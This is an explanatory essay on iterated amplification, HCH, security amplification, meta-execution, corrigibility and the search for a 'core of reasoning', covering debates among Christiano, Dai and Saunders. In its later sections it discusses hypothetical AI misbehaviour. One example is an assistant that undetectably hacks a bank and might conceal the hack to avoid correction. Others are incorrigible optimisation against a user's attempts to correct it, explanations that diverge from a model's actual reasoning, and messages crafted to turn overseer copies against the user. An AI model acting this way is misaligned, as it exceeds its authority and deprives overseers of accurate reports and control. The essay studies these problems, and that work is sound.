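# Iterated amplification and the core of reasoning: how an overseer could certify that an answer was soundly reasoned

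## What is iterated amplification, and what would the overseer have to certify?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system to answer questions that no person could answer alone. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want of them), proposed it in a series of essays in the 2010s, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned it into a concrete algorithm. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the model. Training then teaches the model to give that answer quickly and on its own, and the person repeats the exercise with the improved model. The training step is called distillation because it compresses a slow group effort into one fast model. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the abbreviation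 IDA, which people still use.

The overseer is the person whose answers or evaluations train the model. After enough rounds, the overseer relies on answers they could never have worked out unaided, and needs some reason to accept them.

### The missing grader

Any training method needs a way to score what the model does. A program can score a game of Go, since the rules determine who won, and a person can score photograph labels. Christiano and colleagues want to train models on tasks that neither can score well, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model trained to imitate human planners would inherit their judgement, which may be far from the best available. Training it on how transit systems turn out would mean waiting ten years for each new data point.

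The usual workaround is a proxy, a quick measurement that roughly tracks what people want, such as user satisfaction. This works until a capable system pursues the proxy hard. The easiest way to get high ratings may then be to manipulate the users.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator and defends the design with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse. An overseer who always refuses when the argument is too hard to follow permanently gives up much of what the system could do.

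### The algorithm

Christiano responds by looking for a procedure that turns a system's answers into better ones, rather than asking what a good answer is. *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives a small example in which a person and a question-answering system together answer a question that the system could not answer alone. The system says it does not know whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water. The person asks it how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

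The 2018 algorithm makes this into a training loop. Write H for the human, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H receives a question Q from a chosen range of questions and poses a sub-question Q₁, which a copy of X answers with A₁. H does this k times, for some fixed k, and then writes a final answer A. The system stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A).
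2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict what H does: which sub-questions H asks, and what H finally answers.
3. H′ takes the human's place on many further questions, with copies of X still answering the parts. This yields a large stock of question-and-answer pairs at no cost in human time.
4. X learns from those pairs to go straight from Q to A.

H′ needs far less data than a model that had to learn the whole task, since it learns only how to split questions and combine answers. It also has to keep learning, because X's sub-answers change as X improves. (In the first experiments OpenAI used an algorithm in place of the human.)

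At the start X answers at random, so H has no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then give X the easy parts of a slightly harder question, and X learns that answer too. The loop requires H with several copies of X to do better than one copy of X. Christiano and colleagues note that ten copies which together do 10 per cent better than one would still provide a useful training signal. They also think coordinating copies should be easier than managing people, since copies can work one after another and without office politics. They left to future work whether people can split interesting real-world questions this way. In practice, the training questions must also include the sub-questions, because a model that has only compared whole transit systems won't help with waiting times.

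### One question, split into 121

Suppose the overseer must say which of two transit designs is better, and each question splits into three subquestions, down to level 4. That gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. The table follows one branch, and italics mark the question that the next row splits. Christiano and colleagues supply the questions down to level 3; level 4 continues in the same manner.

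| Level | Questions at this level | The branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | *Which design is better?* |
| 1 | 3 | *Which is more useful?* Which costs less in total? What risks or problems does each carry? |
| 2 | 9 | Which particular needs does each serve well or badly? How many passengers can each carry, and how many will use it? *How well will each perform in general?* |
| 3 | 27 | How often will each be late or out of service? *How do average speeds and waiting times compare?* What does the last mile of the journey cost? |
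| 4 | 81 | How fast does each design move on its busiest route? How long do passengers wait at rush hour? How long do they wait late in the evening? |

A person can answer the 81 questions at the bottom from a timetable or an engineer's estimate. The other 40 each require someone to combine three answers, and nobody in the tree needs to see more than one question and three answers.

Training never builds this whole tree. If distillation worked perfectly and happened in separate rounds, five rounds would be enough. In the first round, the human answers level-4 questions unaided and X learns to answer them. In the second, the human takes level-3 questions, asks X three sub-questions for each and combines the results, and X learns to answer level-3 questions directly. By the fifth round, the human asks X three questions (about usefulness, cost and risks), and each reply reflects the work of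 answering forty questions, which the human never sees.

### HCH, the tree without a bottom

The limit of this process is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first posted in 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano offered this as the best way he had to make a person's "enlightened judgment" precise, while granting that it had plenty of problems.

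In the weak form of HCH, only questions travel down the tree and only answers travel up. The tree therefore can't handle tasks such as sorting a list of a million items, because the whole list would have to fit into the question that the first Hugh reads. Strong HCH also lets each human hold pointers, which are references they can pass along unopened or open a piece at a time. A pointer may lead to data or to another copy of the human, so Hugh can ask a copy a follow-up question or put a third copy in touch with it. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* observes that recursion with pointers is computationally universal, meaning that such a collection of people could in principle carry out any computation a computer can.

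Training aims to make the model answer as HCH would. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human answering with access to a model M, and describes training as repeatedly updating M to imitate Amp(M). HCH is the fixed point of this process, where M answers every question as a human with access to M would. Reaching it would take a perfect predictor, with unlimited data, model size and training time. A real model only approximates HCH's answers, and it may reach them in a different way. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the decomposition and that the learned procedure will generally not mirror it. They see this as an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole is often much more efficient than solving its pieces separately.

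Readers of the post soon found a gap in the definition. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, nobody does the work. And if questions can circle back on themselves, more than one pattern of answers satisfies the definition. A commenter, cousin_it, suggested an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. paulfchristiano agreed that in such cases HCH is a class of solutions, and that ruling out the bad ones would take work. A tree that stops after four levels avoids this problem but is limited in what it can answer.

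Estimates of what a tree of limited people could achieve are largely guesswork. When asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and ten queries, Christiano estimated that it could do something roughly like starting without calculus and arriving at general relativity, provided that the people had pointers. He added that most people were less optimistic. The obvious problem, as cousin_it replied, is that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, so the tree as a whole would have to hold an understanding that no single person in it had.

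### Where the standard of a good answer comes from

The training loop closely resembles that of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through possible moves to find better ones than its model would choose alone, and the model learns to imitate them. In amplification, the human and the copies take the place of the search. AlphaZero's search aims at winning, which the rules of the game define, but amplification has no such external objective.

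In the earlier example of speeds and waiting times, suppose design A averages 32 kilometres an hour and design B averages 26. Passengers wait 4 minutes for A and 6 for B at rush hour, and 20 minutes for A and 10 for B late in the evening. A ten-kilometre trip then takes about 23 minutes on A and 29 on B at rush hour, and about 39 on A and 33 on B in the evening. Which design performs better depends on how one weighs saving an office worker six minutes in the morning against saving a night cleaner six minutes on the way home, and neither arithmetic nor measurement can settle that. The person decides, the transcript records the decision, and the model learns to decide the same way.

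Christiano and colleagues deliberately train without a predefined reward because they want the model to learn people's values as it becomes competent. The more familiar approach specifies a reward first and then trains a model to maximise it. Without that reward, the method depends on how well the person splits questions and combines the answers. If the person combines answers badly, no score would reveal the mistake, and the model would learn to give the bad answer.

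### Four things a judge might certify

The overseer therefore constantly has to judge sub-answers from copies of X and, in versions that train by reward, the model's own answers. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives reward a large role. It describes the idea that the plan consists only of imitation as a misconception. In its account, an overseer with a team of trusted assistants occasionally audits the new model's reasoning in great depth and punishes any sign of subversion. In this report, the judge is whoever decides on an answer after seeing the case for it. A judge's approval could mean several things, and some of them can be true when others are false.

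Certifying an answer could mean certifying that it is true. An overseer could test a claim about solubility with a glass of water, but would have almost no way to test an answer about which transit system to choose. Amplification exists for questions like the one about transit, so the overseer mostly can't certify truth directly.

A judge might instead certify that the argument is sound, meaning that its premises deserve belief and each step supports the next as strongly as claimed. Outside mathematics, a sound argument can still have a false conclusion, as when a careful ridership forecast turns out wrong. A true answer can also come with a worthless argument. To assess an argument, the judge has to understand its terms. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) invents a plan involving "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" and asks how a supervisor who doesn't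 understand the phrase could evaluate it. Its author doubts that any of the IDA algorithms would work well. Amplification tries to handle this by splitting the plan until every piece uses only concepts that some person has, so it depends on how well the plan is split. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano identified concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy as the most interesting obstacle.

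The overseer would also have to certify that the argument produced the answer, since a model may reach its verdict by one route and present another. This possibility is built into iterated amplification, because the distilled model does not run through the tree. A judge who sees all 121 questions with flawless answers has seen the kind of reasoning that shaped the training data, but the computation that picked design A on this occasion may have been different. The FAQ concedes that nothing guarantees a match between the model's explanations and its actual cognition. It hopes that honesty will be the easiest policy under audit, as false accounts tend not to add up when a tax inspector goes through them. That seems reasonable for crude lies but is less convincing for a consistent false account, and the FAQ accepts that everything here depends on audits that are thorough and frequent enough.

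Finally, a judge might certify that the method generally gives right answers, including on questions that nobody will ever check. A good record on checkable questions is evidence of this only if the uncheckable ones are similar in the relevant ways. Small error rates also matter in long chains of work. Ought points out that the person at the top of the tree can ruin the answer alone, and that a mistake in the middle passes upwards unless whoever receives it is careful. If the final answer needed all 121 answers to be right, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of being right, the final answer would be right about 30 per cent of the time. Christiano's agenda therefore includes "reliability amplification", which means combining agents that are right, say, 80 per cent of the time into a group that is almost always right. A majority vote of eleven such agents on a yes-or-no question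 would be right nearly 99 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. But copies of one model are likely to make the same errors, in which case the vote adds little.

To certify that an answer "was soundly reasoned", an overseer must establish that an argument produced the answer and that the argument is sound. The first is a question of fact about the model, though it may be hard to settle. The second depends on a standard of normative reasoning, meaning reasoning as it ought to be done rather than as people or models happen to do it. Mathematics has an agreed standard, proof, which connects a hard problem to a long series of simple steps. *Capability amplification* gives two ways to attack its problem, searching for more general ideas of this kind and working out how agents can collaborate, and recommends the topic to researchers with a philosophical focus.

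### Corrigibility

Christiano does not think every judgement in the tree has to be right, and his reason is corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI system corrigible if it helps its users find and correct mistakes in how they built it, keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions and stay in effective control, and helps ensure that their AI systems go on doing so. Other writers use the word more narrowly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) calls goals corrigible when they allow changes that people request through designated channels.

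Corrigibility is a system's disposition to welcome correction, and it can vary independently of how well the system reasons. It gives amplification some tolerance for error. Each round of copying could move the model a little further from what the overseer wants. But a system that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly can still know that the overseer would like the approximation to improve, so a corrigible system will build successors that match those preferences more closely. Christiano describes this as a broad basin of attraction, where training has to produce a system somewhere inside the basin and the system then works to bring itself closer to what the overseer wants.

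Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal", and thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that could be stated in advance and would matter for analysing AI systems. According to the FAQ, he would be far more pessimistic about the entire agenda if corrigibility proved impossible to learn safely, or fragile once learned. An article that Christiano attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, warns that a system that seems corrigible while it is weaker than people might behave in unforeseen ways once it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano answers that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle for it to reconsider, and that the system would learn it from people who supervise the individual steps of its reasoning. He grants that anything learned this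 way can also fail in the ways that learned behaviour fails.

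## What is the core of reasoning, and why would amplification need one?

The core of reasoning is a small set of ways of thinking that an amplified system would use repeatedly and develop its other abilities from. Nobody has yet specified one. *Amplification and dialogue as mechanisms for safe advanced AI* (Barnes, 2018) described amplification as "bootstrapping a trusted core system", so the core has to be trustworthy before amplification begins. Christiano came to the idea through a security problem. Some messages might turn a helpful person against the user, and in a tree of copies of that person, many copies would read such a message.

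### Attacks that more copies can't outvote

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* separates two ways a copy might go wrong. It may fail by chance, as a person might if, one day in a million, they want to see the world destroyed. Reliability amplification deals with this, because a large group is very unlikely to contain more than one such member at a time. A copy may also fail because of what it reads. Christiano calls a sequence of messages an attack if it makes an agent stop cooperating. A clever argument for sabotage could be an attack, and showing it to ten copies of the same person would not help, because it would persuade all ten.

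A misled copy can also pass the argument to other copies through its answer or its sub-questions, and the argument could mislead them too. Distillation doesn't remove this weakness, since a model that imitates people well will also imitate their bad responses. Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for combining many agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

Christiano's plan is to keep every message simple. Suppose each question has a complexity k, and a group can split any question into simpler ones until it reaches foundational questions, of complexity k₀, that nobody can split further. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on an individual. If k_A is greater than k₀, the group can split any dangerous question into pieces with complexity below k_A, none of which can be an attack. An attack on the group must then be more complex than an attack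 on one person. A group made of such groups should be harder still to attack, and he hopes to continue until no attack is simple enough for anyone to find.

This needs a measure of complexity, and Christiano's tentative one is how hard it would be to hit on a question by chance. Imagine that a person picks questions at random, and let µ(Q) be the probability of picking Q. Then k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so a rarer question is more complex. Half of the time, the person picks in a special way: they think of a random question, imagine answering it, and choose one of the sub-questions that come up. If each question has N sub-questions, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to a sub-question Q′, then

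µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

A sub-question is therefore simpler than the questions it came from if enough of them lead to it. Suppose N is 16 and 64 questions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, lead to the same sub-question. Its chance is at least 64/32, or two, in a billion, which makes it one bit simpler. Christiano's example is "when did [a] happen?", where [a] is an unopened pointer. Someone might ask this to find out whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. A good split discards information, and with 16 sub-questions, each must lose about five bits before it becomes simpler than the original question. Christiano is sure that this is not the right definition and expects that people can find a better one.

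People could test how simple a question must be to be safe. By his estimate, someone who makes up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He suspects that testers who look for trouble would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If so, their questions would be enough to check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack, and he would be surprised if they contained one that worked on a careful overseer. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and doesn't know where in between the attacks would start. These intuitions leave a gap of 22 orders of magnitude. For scale, a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10⁸ two-word sequences and 10²⁸ seven-word sequences.

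### The impoverished overseer

All of this assumes that people can keep splitting questions, but some tasks are hard to split. A bilingual person, for example, may be able to translate a sentence only by reading the whole of it. Christiano proposes splitting such tasks anyway and accepting worse translations. No translator would see a full French sentence, and after enough rounds the system might know no French at all and suggest a dictionary. He calls the resulting overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common queries, impoverished.

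A billion responses would fit in a lookup table, a stored list of questions with their answers. Someone could put every question to a person in advance, record the replies and then do without the person. At 200,000 questions a year, this would take 5,000 person-years, which is a large but finite amount of work. The plan depends on whether the impoverished overseer is universal, meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily smart instead of getting stuck. (*Towards formalizing universality* gives a more formal definition, in terms of what the overseer knows.) If the overseer is universal, Christiano says, the simple questions form a core for reasoning, because a system that consulted the table enough times could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour.

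Some core must exist if people are universal, since the set of every question a person can articulate in a lifetime would be one. But nobody could check a list that long, and Christiano thinks that finding a small core requires a better understanding of intelligence.

Even a universal group would lack facts and skills that individual people have, and would need to get them from reference works or experts. Reading outside material brings back the risk of attack, so the group has to weigh what it might learn against the risk of being misled. Christiano grants that this problem remains, but thinks this may at least separate it from the problem of training the system.

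### Meta-execution

People who are allowed to read only a few words at a time can't read the whole question they are supposed to split. Christiano's answer is meta-execution, in which a tree of people also decides how to split each question. Ought describes this as an extra level of indirection, because meta-execution consults a tree of people about what a person should do wherever the ordinary method would consult that person directly.

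Large objects take the form of trees of short messages, in which each message can contain pointers to others. Take the question "Did the Dust Bowl cause the Great Depression?" One possible tree for it is:

| Message | What a copy sees on opening it |
|---|---|
| #1 | What should an agent do after receiving #2? |
| #2 | The question whether #3 caused #4 |
| #3 | The event whose name is #5 |
| #4 | The event whose name is #6 |
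| #5 | The word "Dust", followed by #7 |
| #6 | The word "Great", followed by #8 |
| #7 | The word "Bowl" |
| #8 | The word "Depression" |

The work might go as follows:

1. The first copy sees only #1. It asks a second copy what kind of question #2 is. The second copy opens #2 and replies that it asks whether one event caused another.
2. The first copy asks a third what to check first in a question of that kind. The third replies that the supposed cause has to come before the effect.
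3. The first copy concludes that the agent should find out when each of the two events began. This is the decision about how to split the question, and the copy that made it still doesn't know which events are involved.
4. The two new questions about dates go through the same process. Other copies open #3 and #4 and look the events up.
5. A further copy learns that the supposed cause belongs to the 1930s and the effect began in 1929, and answers no.

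In Ought's example, the tree goes down to single letters, so the copies must also work out what the sentence means. In Christiano's version, each run has a budget, such as a billion operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation, and a copy that asks a question must pass on part of its budget with the question.

Christiano's simplest example of the security benefit is a person who fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution an attacker can't just send the phrase, because each copy of the person reads one word of it and answers the other copies' questions about that word. The attacker would have to get the copies to compose the phrase themselves, which is harder if the copies vary their wording at random.

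Bad arguments are more difficult, since somebody eventually has to judge them, and a system smarter than people might produce arguments that convince them whether or not the conclusion is right. Under meta-execution, nobody would judge the whole argument. One copy might ask whether conclusion #9 follows from premises #10 and #11, and others would work on parts of that question. By Christiano's test, people have evaluated an argument wrongly if, once they fully understood how it persuaded them, they would not think it should have. He then imagines an argument that passes this test at every level. The argument convinces people, the account of how it did so also convinces them, and so on. He found it very hard to think of a plainly wrong argument like this, and was not sure that such an argument should be called unreasonable. This makes it harder to certify soundness, because a judge with one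 mistaken standard could apply it at every level and approve each time.

The group can also do harm even when every copy behaves well. People with pointers can together carry out any computation, so a harmful program could run on copies who each perform one harmless step. One critic concluded that the system as a whole remains quite vulnerable, no matter how hard it is to corrupt a single copy. Christiano later conceded that meta-execution can't work on its own, but he still considered the basic approach to security plausible.

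### Two kinds of overseer

William Saunders, another alignment researcher, noticed that discussions of amplification mixed up two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as time allows, and handles any request in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along without reading it. Saunders estimates that Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs corresponds to between 10 and 38 words of typical English. In the transit example, the person who compares speeds and waiting times reads an eight-word question and three answers, which is more than Christiano feels safe with.

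People could try high-bandwidth oversight today. It draws on their common sense and leaves many difficult decisions to competent humans who can consider a case as a whole, but its security problem grows with every copy added. Low-bandwidth oversight is meant to scale, but it requires much more work in advance. People must find ways to split tasks into tiny pieces, define corrigibility precisely enough to check those splits, and understand metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. Saunders now describes this as humans first working out explicitly how to reason and an AI system then learning from that, rather than the system learning how to reason from humans directly.

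Saunders points out that a low-bandwidth overseer could always be replaced by a lookup table, so anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do a task should doubt that the overseer could. He also warns against combining optimism about two different versions of amplification. Someone might find amplification plausible while picturing thoughtful people with an afternoon to spare, which is the high-bandwidth version, and then grow more confident because Christiano is confident, even though Christiano's confidence is mostly about the low-bandwidth version. Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he had separated the two. Christiano does not rule out high-bandwidth oversight, because other techniques might make the distilled model robust even if its overseer is not.

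### What a core has to do

Two harmless-looking questions can produce what Christiano calls incorrigible optimisation, the problem he most wants to avoid. Suppose the group asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. The resulting system pursues an approximation of the user's values as hard as it can, and the user's attempts to correct the approximation would interfere with that. Christiano says people need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause this problem, because being sensible is not enough to avoid it.

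Christiano discussed the remedy in 2018, in the comments on Wei Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, which questions whether what a person knows about being helpful survives when work is split into small pieces. He suggested that a copy should treat its beliefs about the user's values as best guesses and ask what to do given that, since an agent that remembers it is guessing will see the point of finding out more. If it notices that it is planning to prevent a meddlesome human from stopping it, it should recognise that step as bad. Even when the user only asks for toast, Christiano would have the copies consider the pros and cons of a method while they devise it, and not look only for the fastest. He admitted that he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

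In the same discussion he stated two requirements for a core:

- It does no incorrigible optimisation as amplification proceeds.
- It becomes more competent as amplification proceeds, including at modelling the user, detecting ambiguities, and weighing the value of more information against safety.

The core need not be competent at the start. Christiano was not optimistic about finding one that was already good at those tasks, and he agreed that a small core cannot reliably detect ambiguities. A few rounds of amplification would not be enough either, and the system would probably have to look things up in the world. It gains computation and information along the way.

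Either requirement is easy to satisfy alone, but it is hard to find something small that satisfies both. A table that answers every question with a refusal never optimises for anything. A universal Turing machine (a simple abstract computer that can run any program) has short rules and can do more with more time and memory, but it runs harmful programs as well as helpful ones.

Wei Dai pressed Christiano on where incorrigibility begins. Suppose a user asks a system to make some money, and it undetectably hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano replied that this is incompetence, and that such errors are impossible to avoid in general. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would correct it. He aims to avoid incorrigible failures reliably, which he finds much more plausible because they require the system to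 do something actively wrong. The system would also need enough competence to stay in the basin of attraction, where a corrigible system helps to correct its own flaws. Dai objected that until a system models people about as well as a typical human does, it must either refuse most useful work or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano doubted that such a system would be much more dangerous overall, because modelling the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is. Both were arguing from intuition and wanted experiments.

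### Written rules or a person's habits

A core could be explicit, meaning a set of rules that people have written down and understand. Or it could be implicit in one person's policy, meaning whatever that person would reply to each simple question. The billion-entry table would be implicit in this sense, because it would contain every answer but no explanation of why those answers, used together, lead to good reasoning. Christiano estimates that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it uses an explicit core, and the same chance that it uses a "messy core learned from humans".

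He expects that an explicit core would make amplification much easier to analyse and might also make verification much easier. A judge with written rules could check whether each step follows them and separately assess whether the rules are good, whereas with an implicit core the judge could check only that a step is what the person would have done.

Dai asked why anyone would still need people or amplification if the rules were explicit enough to follow mechanically. The people would be "human transistors", and a programmer could write the algorithm instead. Christiano replied that the algorithm might work but be hopelessly slow, and amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. He also said that people who see only small inputs can still express much more than hand-written code can, but he considered speed the more important reason.

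Christiano sees the search for an explicit core as a natural project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents. He thinks that if MIRI's research adds value, it will most likely be by finding such a core, not a recipe for general AI. He expects the core to look more like a solution to metaphilosophy, which would automate how people work out questions such as what the right theory of decision-making is, than to contain that theory itself. According to Christiano, MIRI's leaders had rejected this view of what to work on because they expected the approximation of an idealised algorithm to work differently.

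### Other meanings of "core"

Dai uses the phrase more broadly. In the same discussion he writes of a "meta-philosophy / 'core of reasoning'" as good as the one people have, meaning whatever lets people improve their own methods over the long run, including how they learn what matters. Christiano's core could meet both of his requirements and still fall short of Dai's broader sense. Christiano acknowledges that questions such as whether values drift during long deliberation would remain unsolved, and that an amplified system could admit ignorance about them or hand them to another process.

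People also ask whether corrigibility has a simple core, where "core" means a short description of what makes a system corrigible. Yudkowsky thinks that one probably exists and is simpler than a description of everything people value, but that training on labelled examples is unlikely to find it because deference is unnatural for a mind. Such a description would help with Christiano's first requirement, since the overseer could use it to identify which optimisation to avoid. It wouldn't help the overseer split a question about dates or transit systems, so the second requirement would be as hard to meet as before.

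## Can a small core keep the judgment that people cannot put into words?

Wei Dai thought a small core probably couldn't keep this judgment. His post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* starts with a bilingual person who can translate a sentence only by reading all of it. Christiano was willing to split sentences anyway and accept worse translations. Dai suspected that being helpful depends on the same kind of skill. If so, splitting a user's request would also make the group worse at working out what the user wants and at keeping the user in control.

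### Dai's premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. People can use much of what they know only on whole tasks. Dai compares a translator's knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a neural network, which nobody can draw on except by giving the network the kind of input it learned from.
2. An overseer who sees only small inputs never meets a whole task, and so can't use this knowledge.
3. Understanding a request depends on such knowledge, and so does splitting the request in a corrigible way.
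4. The group can't safely recover the knowledge from outside sources.

If all four are true, the impoverished overseer reads requests too literally and doesn't notice when one of them has two meanings.

Dai looked for evidence about corrigibility in what he does when he tries to be helpful in this sense. He builds a picture of the user from everything he knows about that person and about people in general. He uses it to work out what the request means, then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values, giving most weight to keeping the user in control. He can't say how he builds the picture or how he weighs the request against the values.

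Another commenter, zhukeepa, gave the example of a very awkward man who takes slips of paper with clever replies on a date and reads from them when he is stuck. A friend can easily tell him to stop, but it is much harder to explain what is wrong with the slips well enough that he also avoids similar mistakes. Christiano accepted that examples like this may be good evidence that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but he disputed that an AI system has to share it to be safe.

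### A sentence in two halves

Dai asked Christiano to take apart a sentence with a subtle ambiguity. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and ends "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". The writer may mean that only some of the undisciplined children were this restless, or that the undisciplined children generally were. A translator may have to choose one meaning if the target language has no phrase that allows both.

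In his reply, Christiano sketched a method that tries every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, the group does three things:

1. It lists the plausible meanings of the left part and how plausible each one is.
2. It does the same for the right part.
3. It takes each pair of meanings and asks what the two could mean together, and how plausible that is.

Cutting between "class" and "couldn't" gives a noun phrase referring to some children and a verb phrase describing them as restless. Together they produce the first reading, and neither half alone suggests the second. Christiano said the group would have to go "a lot deeper" to find the second reading. He wasn't sure the group could do this without searching a very large database for similar uses, or deliberately looking for nearby meanings that the writer might have confused with the literal one. The sentence has 20 words, so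 there are 19 places to cut it and about 1.8 billion ways to keep cutting until only single words remain.

This example is a single sentence that Christiano worked through quickly, but it supports Dai. A fluent reader can notice both meanings at once, while Christiano, who proposed the method, could only guess how the group would find the second. The example doesn't show that a large enough group would miss the second meaning. Christiano puts no limit on the size of the tree, because training later compresses the tree's answers into a fast model.

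He does accept that the sub-questions can't be much harder to learn to answer than the original task, since the model has to learn to answer them too. Dai thought that splitting a task might often break this rule. In 2018, models could learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew they could not learn enough linguistics to translate by working through the sub-questions. That example is weaker now that language models can also discuss grammar and idiom. His other example holds up better. A model might learn from data to predict some property of a molecule, while people who split the task might have to simulate quantum mechanics, and to work out the theory first if they didn't know it.

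Christiano replied that the group could use whatever shortcut the model uses, including a pattern that predicts well for reasons nobody knows. Somebody would then need a separate argument that the shortcut is safe. So even on Christiano's account, the system would have some skill that nobody could put into words, and that skill would be the machine's rather than a person's.

### Mechanical steps or judgement

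William Saunders hoped that preparation could make up for small inputs. The copies see little at a time, but people could spend as long as they liked training them beforehand. People could write an "overseer's manual" on how splitting a request can go wrong, and try out queries that might mislead the copies.

Dai's remark about human transistors was a response to this idea, and it leads to a dilemma. If the manual covers everything, a program could replace the copies. If the copies have to add judgment that the manual leaves out, they need to see the context in which that judgment works, which makes their inputs too large for anyone to check the full range for attacks.

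Christiano mainly replied that amplification could speed up a program too slow to use, which concedes that the people may turn out to be unnecessary. Dai wondered whether an approximation designed specifically for that program would do better. Christiano had no objection but knew of no alternative that could compete with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward.

His other reply, that people given small inputs can still express more than hand-written code can, is more relevant to judgement. In one of his examples, someone asks a copy for facts that relate humans, age and the ocean, and the copy answers that young humans do not know how to swim in the ocean. The question is short enough for people to check in advance, but the copy answers it from general knowledge, not from a manual. A lookup table could replace the copy, but people would have to ask somebody for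 the answers to put in it.

Dai's dilemma therefore overlooks the possibility that a small question can draw on judgement nobody has written down, though only judgement about small questions. As one commenter observed, a person who sees a single word can think of sentences in which it would be ambiguous. But they can't tell whether the text at hand is one of them. Small inputs keep people from using knowledge that depends on context, but not the rest of what they know. This is a weaker claim than Dai's premise, but it still counts against a small core, because the meaning of most requests depends on context.

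### Learning the missing judgement

The group might also acquire the knowledge it lacks. For translation, Christiano had suggested that the group could consult outside sources, including human experts, and store what it learned in a form as rich as anything training would have produced. For corrigibility, the group would study what "being helpful" and "keeping the user in control" involve before splitting any requests.

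Dai objected that copies limited to following literal instructions contribute very little to this, so it isn't clear why anyone would use them rather than train a model on the outside sources directly. Dai's second objection was that the problem of size applies here too. If the group learns from an expert in large pieces, it may corrupt the expert and then learn a corrupted idea of helpfulness, but if it learns in small pieces, it won't get all the information it needs.

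Christiano answered a similar question by saying that shortness is only one of many reasons to consider an input safe. A grammar printed in 1950 is long, but nobody wrote it to manipulate an overseer. A search of a million sentences can also return a single number. So the group may be able to learn a lot about language safely. It is harder to see how the group could learn what a particular user wants. It would have to ask that user or someone who knows people well, and the answers would depend on how it asked, so Dai's objection holds for this kind of knowledge.

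The group also has to learn from its mistakes. When a neural network mistranslates a sentence, training adjusts all its weights a little. In a tree, one large set of copies may have judged how likely the first meaning was, and another set how likely the second was. It isn't obvious which copy made the mistake. A programmer debugging translation software can check whether an intermediate result sounds right. Dai pointed out that the copies can't do this because they lack the intuition about whole sentences that the programmer uses.

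Saunders suggested starting from the correct answer and working backwards, asking at each step how to improve the sub-answers. Christiano expected to add the failure to a stored record of experience and trust whatever mechanism uses that record to make decisions. When Dai asked where that mechanism would come from, Christiano said that some trial and error was unavoidable and that people should be scared of it.

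### Honest mistakes

Even if Dai is right and the overseer misunderstands a lot, that alone wouldn't make it incorrigible in Christiano's sense. In the bank hack example, the assistant didn't know its user would object, and Christiano attributed the hack to incompetence. He counts a system as "trying to do what the user wants" if it aims at whatever the user wants, even if it is wrong about what that is.

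Saunders, who broadly defended the same approach, classified the case differently. In his view, the assistant had a rough model of the user's morals and optimised for it too hard. It could have avoided this without knowing the user any better, because it only needed to know that optimising for an approximation is risky and that it could ask. In his own example of a plain mistake, the user doesn't mind robbing the bank but does mind going to jail, and ends up there because the assistant underestimates the police.

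If Saunders is right about the bank, an overseer that tends to ask questions could avoid many of the errors that worried Dai, even if it understands people poorly. But the assistant still has to notice that there is something to ask about, and the sentence about the children suggests that it sometimes won't.

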